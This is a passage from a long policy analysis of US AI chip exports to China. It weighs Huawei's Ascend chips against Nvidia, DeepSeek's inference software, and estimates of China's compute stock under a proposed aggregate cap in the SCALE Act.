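Sales to China could even bring that expansion forward. Huawei keeps most of its Ascends at home because Chinese customers are waiting for them. If American chips met some of that demand, Huawei would have more to sell in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, which is the result Sacks most wanted to avoid. Huawei has already begun on a small scale. TechNode reported that Huawei's cloud business was offering Ascend 950 computing overseas, a day before the site published *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend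 chips* (2026).

Huawei's market share is weak evidence of which company buyers would choose if they could buy freely from either. Xu said that, based on the data Huawei can collect, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) also reports the claim, citing The Register. Huawei gave no figures and did not explain its method. The claim is plausible, but the US and Chinese governments were keeping Nvidia out of most of the Chinese market at the time.

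### Engineering feedback

The argument that Huawei learns from its customers has good support, and one of the best examples involves Nvidia. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice. According to Lee, Nvidia's chips had a bottleneck in moving data, and DeepSeek suggested design changes. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) dates the visit to around the release of DeepSeek's V3 model in 2024. The story is second-hand, but chip designers do rely on demanding customers to find problems that their own tests miss.

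DeepSeek now does similar work for Huawei. Its attempt to train a model on Ascends failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, but it has since had much more success with inference. On 1 December 2026 it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT, and said the system was already serving a large number of users. A person close to the company told 凤凰网 that working with makers of Chinese chips such as Ascend was one of its priorities for the year.

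DeepSeek's operating figures cover two hours, during which requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. Half received the first word of the answer within 277 milliseconds, and answers then appeared at about 138 tokens a second. Those are good speeds for a commercial service.

DeepSeek reports that each chip processed 929,600 input tokens a second, but the system reused stored results from earlier requests for 97.2 percent of them. Each chip therefore computed about 26,030 tokens a second (929,600 × 0.028). DeepSeek did not publish results for the same traffic on an American chip, so neither figure shows how the chip compares with Nvidia's.

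The figures also don't cover training. Engineers can tune inference software for one finished model and keep the benefit, but during training the model keeps changing. DeepSeek's success with inference and failure with training fit Beijing's decision to allow H200s for training only.

To prevent this cooperation, American sales would have had to take up most of DeepSeek's attention, because a single excellent customer can find many of a chip's faults. DeepSeek was already using Nvidia's chips when it began working with Huawei. A larger supply of American chips might have slowed that work, since engineers have little reason to struggle with Ascend if they can get something better. But a company that had seen Washington ban the H20 and then allow it again would probably have wanted a second supplier anyway.

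For training, selling more chips could make a real difference. When a Chinese company trains a model on H200s, it isn't using that model to find and fix the problems with training on Ascend. Dependence probably does sustain itself here, but the same sales provide computing power for developing better models, which is what the export controls are supposed to restrict.

### How strong CUDA's hold is

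DeepSeek's inference software, DeepInfer, also bears on whether developers will stay with CUDA, because it runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). The version published in December supports Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend 950, and other companies can use and modify it freely.

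DeepSeek has also released an Ascend version of DeepGEMM, its matrix multiplication library. Developers call it the same way on Nvidia and Ascend chips, so they have less code to rewrite and debug when they switch. In the earlier example, one company would pay most of the $20 million and the others would pay only to adapt its work, rather than each paying the full amount.

Shared code for Ascends weakens CUDA's hold in a way that export policy cannot easily reverse, because the code remains available even if a company stops buying Ascends and goes back to CUDA. Selling US chips to China could slow the writing of more code, but DeepSeek has already written a good deal.

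DeepInfer would also make it easier for a company to return to Nvidia if the trade restrictions ended, because the company would not have to rewrite everything. That would help Nvidia compete on the quality of its chips, but the company would still be far from dependent on them.

CUDA still has a strong position in training and among small buyers. AsiaOne reports that the H200 is particularly useful for training when used with Nvidia's software. The RTX PRO 5500 orders will keep more developers on CUDA if Nvidia fills them. Chinese companies also own many older Nvidia chips and rent newer ones abroad, so new exports under a pegged limit would be only one of several reasons for developers to keep using CUDA. The November 2026 licensing rule for foreign data centres may weaken another of those reasons by reducing the number of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can rent.

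### What Nvidia earns

Nvidia's sales to China are now a very small part of its business.

| | Quarter to 26 July 2026 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data-centre revenue | $89.0 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China | under 1 percent of data-centre revenue | $2.4 billion (2.2 percent) |

Huang has said that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market from a near-monopoly to effectively nothing. Nvidia told investors in August that it could not easily offer a competitive data-centre product that both governments would approve for wide sale, and that it had not managed to sell all the H200s it was allowed to export.

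Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter after October, with no sales of data-centre AI chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A forecast of zero is not always reliable. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia also left China out of its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion there. This time, however, Nvidia has also said it has stopped shipping. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

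Losing Chinese customers does not seem to threaten Nvidia's research, because the company has plenty of spare cash. In the quarter to October, its total operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, nearly twelve times what it earned from licensed sales to China.

Revenue from China could matter more in future. If Nvidia could sell a tenth of the six million RTX PRO 5500s that Chinese companies have ordered, it would bring in about $6.8 billion. Its other customers may also spend less one day, which would make a large Chinese market more valuable. But as long as Nvidia cannot meet demand, a sale to China partly replaces a sale to another customer, so it adds less to Nvidia's total revenue than its price.

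The argument is stronger for a smaller American designer, which might need Chinese revenue to pay for its next chip. The bill does little for such a company, because it limits exports of each product to half of that product's American sales.

### Has Washington used its leverage?

Control over chip supplies gives the most leverage when the customer cannot go long without chips. The US had this leverage over ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, which had broken the terms of an earlier sanctions settlement. ZTE depended on American chips and soon stopped its main operations. Commerce lifted the ban in July, after the company had paid a $1 billion penalty and replaced its board.

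Cutting off AI chips would put pressure on China more slowly than cutting off parts did on ZTE. ZTE needed a constant flow of parts to make its products, but an AI company can keep using the chips it already has. If Washington stopped exports, Chinese developers would keep their H200s and lose only future deliveries, along with some repairs and software updates. The threat of a cutoff therefore becomes weaker as Washington lets them stockpile more chips.

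Renting chips to China would give the United States more leverage than selling them, because an American cloud company can cut off access in minutes. Moolenaar made a similar case for controlled cloud access in 2025, before his committee turned against it. Judged on leverage alone, his original position was better.

Each time Washington uses its leverage, it also loses some of it. In May 2019, a year after the ZTE ban, Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. 凤凰网 describes this as when many Chinese technology companies first understood concretely that they could lose access to a chip or an operating system overnight. It presents DeepSeek's work with Huawei seven years later as a result. Washington demonstrated the same risk again when it banned H20 sales in April 2025.

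Recent bargaining over AI chips has mostly involved offering access, not threatening to remove it. The United States approved H200 sales after trade negotiations with China. Its leverage came from the earlier ban, and the approval gave up some of that leverage. Beijing then blocked most of the imports, which suggests that it either did not value the concession very highly or cared more about Huawei's market.

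A pegged limit would give Washington little leverage. Once China can make a chip in large numbers, losing access to an American chip of about the same quality is only an inconvenience. The loss would matter more during a shortage, when Chinese companies could not replace the lost supply, and to customers who had built everything on CUDA, but neither problem would be likely to change Beijing's policy on an important question. To create strong dependence, the United States would have to sell chips far better than China's, as it did with the H200, and accept that China would gain more computing power.

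### Whether delay is enough

Critics of the dependence argument say China will replace American chips whatever the United States does, and China's record supports them. Chinese companies turned to Huawei when the United States banned exports, and Beijing told them to use domestic chips when the United States allowed exports again. Selling chips slightly better than Huawei's would be unlikely to persuade Chinese officials to give up a goal they have pursued under both US policies.

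Supporters can answer that dependence does not have to be permanent, because delay is valuable in itself. Under Huawei's plans, its best chip becomes about 46 percent more powerful each year, so a one-year delay would leave it about a third less powerful at any given date (1 − 1/1.46). If AI is advancing quickly, that gap could matter a great deal during the most important years.

But American sales have to cause the delay, and it is hard to see how they would at present. Huawei's shortages of memory and advanced silicon come from other export controls, and American chip sales do not make them worse. Sales could plausibly slow Huawei by lowering the prices it can charge and by keeping training work on Nvidia's chips, but nobody appears to have measured either effect. The modest volumes the bill would permit seem unlikely to cause a delay of a full year.

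The case for selling would be stronger if Huawei had unsold chips, because American chips at or just above the Chinese level could then take orders that Huawei needed. Falling Ascend prices, shorter delivery times and idle production lines would all be signs of this. The SCALE Act does not require Commerce to look for these signs. It allows sales once a Chinese chip passes the production test, even if Huawei still has more orders than it can fill.

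## How much compute sales would add, and the cap on the total

Opponents of chip sales argue that, as long as Huawei cannot meet demand, every American chip sold to China adds to the country's total compute. This is true even when the American chip is no faster than Huawei's, so a limit on the performance of each chip cannot prevent it.

Analysts compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one. A chip at the SCALE Act's ceiling would count as about 0.87 with the Ascend 910C as the benchmark. Selling China 600,000 of those chips instead of 600,000 H200s would reduce the added compute by only 13 percent, so the number of chips matters much more than the bill's margin.

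### Output plus imports

Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s. H200 imports would change China's supply for the year as follows:

total = imports + the larger of zero and (output − d × imports)

Here d is displacement, the amount of Huawei output that China loses for each H200 it imports. If d is one half, China loses one H200's worth of Ascends for every two H200s it imports.

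| H200s imported | No displacement | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 980,000 | 930,000 | 880,000 |
| 600,000 | 1,480,000 | 1,180,000 | 880,000 |
| 890,000 | 1,770,000 | 1,325,000 | 890,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 3,880,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Imports can displace no more than Huawei's entire output, so displacement matters less as imports grow. With three million H200s, China would have 3.4 times Huawei's current output even if Huawei stopped making chips.

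The first column is probably the most accurate for 2026, because Huawei had more orders than it could fill. The Institute for Progress also argues that Beijing can limit displacement by creating demand for Chinese chips, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. That would protect Huawei's sales even after the shortage ended.

American sales could still reduce Huawei's output in later years by leaving it less money to invest. McGuire's central forecast for 2027 is two million Ascend 950s, equivalent to about one million H100s. To cancel out 600,000 imported H200s, Huawei would have to lose about 60 percent of that output. Lower prices might cost Huawei at most about $2 billion a year, which seems unlikely to cause so large a drop because Huawei is mainly short of memory and advanced silicon.

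### How many H200s China could get

The best-known estimate comes from CNAS, which calculated in January 2026 that the new rule would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s. It started with Epoch AI's figures for worldwide sales: about two million H200s, plus AMD MI325Xs equal to another 97,000. It assumed that American customers had bought 85 percent of them, and the rule allows exports of up to half of US sales:

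(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 ÷ 2 ≈ 890,000

CNAS expected this figure to grow little, because American buyers had switched to better chips. The figure would rise to 2.3 million if the administration also licensed the H100 and the other models within the rule's ceilings.

CNAS described 890,000 H200s as more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, but its estimate of Chinese output now looks too low. It used 390,000 H200-equivalents, the average of a SemiAnalysis forecast that assumed a severe memory shortage and a higher forecast from Bloomberg. CNAS warned that output could be much higher, and Epoch AI's later figure for Huawei alone is more than twice as high. The permitted H200s would double China's supply for the year on Epoch AI's figure and more than triple it on CNAS's.

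McGuire's scenario of three million H200s sold in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027 predates the rule, and the 50 percent condition prevents sales on that scale unless the administration changes it. McGuire estimates that the 2026 sales would equal about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced that year. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China.

Demand seems to have been on the scale of McGuire's scenario. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Mast published licence records that the government normally keeps confidential. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved over 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Some of the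 buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

Most of the large approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, which fits reports of a per-customer cap. But a company could apparently get approval for more than that in total. ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips and, through a subsidiary, another 75,000 from AMD.

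AMD probably could not have shipped everything BIS approved. On the figures CNAS used, AMD had sold about 73,000 MI325Xs worldwide, so the 50 percent condition would limit sales to China to roughly 31,000. The records list approvals for at least 225,000 AMD chips. AMD could not have used most of those approvals unless it has since sold many more MI325Xs in the United States, or some of the approvals are for the MI308X, a weaker chip it made for China.

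According to the records, none of the approved transactions had shipped as of 11 May. Later deliveries were modest. If Nvidia charged $25,000 for each H200, its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would be 96,000 chips, about 11 percent of Huawei's output for the year. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would add far more if Beijing let them in.

### What the extra compute would do

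Chinese developers say they are short of compute. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called the shortage its biggest constraint, including in its December 2025 technical paper on the V3.2 model. Feith cites similar public statements by leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. Companies that want import permits have a motive to complain, but their orders for millions of inferior Nvidia chips suggest the shortage is real.

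More chips let a company train a larger model, finish training sooner or run more experiments before committing to a design. A company that used 75,000 H200s for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed would complete about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 70 times the computation needed to train DeepSeek's V3, released in late 2024, which used 37 billion active weights per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

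That lead would not last long, because training runs grow quickly. McGuire puts the growth in compute for the largest runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018. A company that had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and bought 75,000 H200s would have 1.75 times as much compute, an increase equal to nearly five months of that growth.

Several Chinese internet companies have each received 10,000 H200s, which they could use to serve users. In the published results that Huawei used for comparison, an H100 running DeepSeek-R1 generated 2,172 tokens per second. Suppose a company used 6,250 of its chips to generate answers and the rest to process prompts, the same proportions as in Huawei's own test. At the H100's rate, it would generate 13.6 million tokens per second, or about 27,000 answers of 500 tokens every second. A model that reasons at length before answering may generate ten times as many tokens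 per answer, which would cut the number of answers to a tenth.

McGuire identifies a third use for American chips. With enough of them, Chinese cloud companies could build large data centres abroad and compete with American cloud companies. Supporters of sales worry about the same competition, but they expect it to come from Huawei's chips.

These quantities are small compared with the American total. The United States may have the equivalent of 38 million H100s by the end of 2026, and 600,000 H200s would be 1.6 percent of that. But the chips in Hong Kong could supply one Chinese company on nearly the scale of xAI, a leading American laboratory, if Beijing chose to concentrate them. xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

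China has little on that scale today. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What China already has

The aggregate cap depends on China's whole stock of chips, which nobody outside the Chinese government can count directly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources, in H100-equivalents:

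| Source | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue. Nearly half of the compute in that row comes from 1.5 million H20s, which the conversion arguably undervalues. Together they have the arithmetic throughput of 224,000 H100s but as much memory bandwidth as 1.25 million H200s.

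Smuggling is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI used two methods. On the export side, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that: servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold.

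The central estimate was 530,000 from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side. Combining them gave 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's figure mainly because Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the newer Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100s. The agreement between the two sides supports the combined estimate only modestly, because both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thought investigators might have detected anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of all smuggling.

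Trade records provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The amount of compute China rents is the least certain figure of all. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly everything that cloud companies could rent out after supplying the leading American laboratories, so China cannot plausibly be using all of it. King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure, which comes from reported deals.

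One such deal lets Tencent use 15,000 Blackwell B200s from a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips equal about 37,500 H100s, so it would take 18 deals of that size to reach King's lower figure. Feith adds that a gap in the rules apparently let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips outright for about a year, until BIS issued guidance in May 2026.

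Rented chips seem useful for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in communicating with a distant data centre. The chips in a training run must exchange data with each other very quickly, but they can all be in one building in Malaysia while the engineers work in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models in Southeast Asia. The November 2026 licensing rule may reduce this access, though many of the rental contracts run for five to seven years.

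Two other figures support ChinaTalk's total. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also reached about 2.8 million. Its author admitted that the work involved a good deal of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong. A reader's comment on the first article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If those are 16-bit operations, that equals 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

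### Is China already over the cap?

Moolenaar's August 2025 letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, called for an "ever-widening" gap between the two countries' total compute and warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". The letter proposes a cap of 10 percent of the US total and the bill proposes 5 percent, but neither explains its figure.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That gives a US stock of about 14.4 million, 5 percent of which is 720,000. The table compares the 720,000 with ChinaTalk's central estimates.

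| What counts as China's stock | H100-equivalents | Share of US stock |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips only | 904,000 | 6.3% |
| Plus legal imports | 1,364,000 | 9.5% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1,816,000 | 12.6% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2,842,000 | 19.7% |

On these figures, China's own chips alone exceeded the cap. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, all four sources count toward the cap, which puts China at nearly four times the permitted level.

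This result doesn't depend on the most doubtful estimates. If we exclude smuggled and rented chips and use the low end of ChinaTalk's range for the other two sources, China still has 955,000 H100-equivalents, or 6.6 percent of the U.S. total. To bring that within the 5 percent cap, the United States would need 19.1 million, nearly all the compute in the world at the time. Excluding the H20, which falls below the bill's definition of AI hardware, lowers the figure in the table's second row to 7.9 percent.

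Other estimates mostly agree:

- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented chips. That is about 7 percent of the US stock.
- Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of October 2026 gives China about 10 percent of the world's compute, or 14 percent of the US stock.
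- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China at 15 percent, a ratio of 20 percent.

King is the exception, estimating that China will own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States in 2026. But King also thinks rentals could already increase China's compute by more than 60 percent. If China owned 4 percent as much as the United States, a 60 percent increase would bring it to 6.4 percent.

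If the bill were in force today, Commerce would therefore have to presume denial for almost every application, even for the A100, which came out in 2020, so American companies would sell very few AI chips in China. The 110 percent limit would matter only to an applicant who had overcome that presumption.

Moolenaar's original cap was a little less restrictive. It was twice as high, and in his letter he counted only Chinese production and chips sold into China, which come to the 9.5 percent in the second row. His cap would leave room for about 76,000 H200s.

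### How the cap could loosen

The cap rises with the American stock, which is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The projection below assumes that this growth continues and that the United States keeps its 72 percent share.

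It also assumes that the stock inside China grows by 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year. Huawei would supply 880,000 of those and smugglers 480,000, which is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Other Chinese makers and licensed imports would supply the rest.

| End of year | US stock | 5 percent of it | Stock inside China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14.4 million | 0.7 million | 1.8 million | 12.6% |
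| 2026 | 38 million | 1.9 million | 3.3 million | 8.6% |
| 2027 | 98 million | 4.9 million | 4.8 million | 4.9% |

China would fall just below the cap at the end of 2027, about when Commerce would set its first limit if the bill became law in January 2027. A million rented H100-equivalents would keep China above the cap, as would slower construction of American data centres or a Chinese starting stock as large as Epoch AI's customs-based estimate implies.

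At that point, how much American companies could sell would depend on whether Commerce counted smuggled chips. If Commerce left them out of the total because it could not verify them, China's share would be about 3.5 percent, with room for 1.5 million H200s. Including them would leave room for about 100,000, so an official who took smuggling seriously would have to refuse legal sales that a less careful one could approve.

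### Objections to limiting compute

Critics can fairly object that a legal limit should not depend on a quantity this uncertain, because ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude. It asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none gave a figure. It recommends that the government require cloud companies to identify their customers. The bill's licence requirement for remote access would reveal some rentals, but the bill doesn't require companies to report existing rentals.

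The choice of measure adds to the uncertainty. The bill applies the cap to each metric separately. If the Secretary of Commerce designated the H20 as AI hardware, which the bill allows, China's stock would look much larger on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Other measures may favour the United States. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on Epoch AI's index of inference performance, which accounts for memory and the links between chips, compared with 2.6-fold on arithmetic. Newer chips probably account for much of the difference, and most of those are in the United States.

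McGuire writes that China already equals or surpasses the United States in talent, data and electricity generation. If so, chips are what it lacks, and China can use each one it imports immediately. The 890,000 H200s in the CNAS estimate would draw about 0.6 gigawatts before counting cooling and other equipment, which is less than one large nuclear reactor produces. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that Washington should concentrate on clean energy for data centres, attracting engineers and promoting innovation. These matter too, but they do not make extra chips less useful to China.

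Brookings also expects restrictions to speed up China's own chip development. Feith replies that Beijing's drive for self-reliance predates the chip controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions. That history weakens the claim that selling chips would lead Beijing to ease its drive for self-reliance, though the controls may still have affected how fast Huawei moved.

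Scarcity may also push Chinese developers to get more out of each chip, as DeepSeek has done. That would justify sales only if a larger supply made them much less efficient. Adding 600,000 H200s to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents already in China would increase the stock by a third, so their efficiency would have to fall by a quarter to cancel the gain. That seems unlikely, because engineers who have learned to save compute would still know how. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, and American developers can apply them to far more chips.
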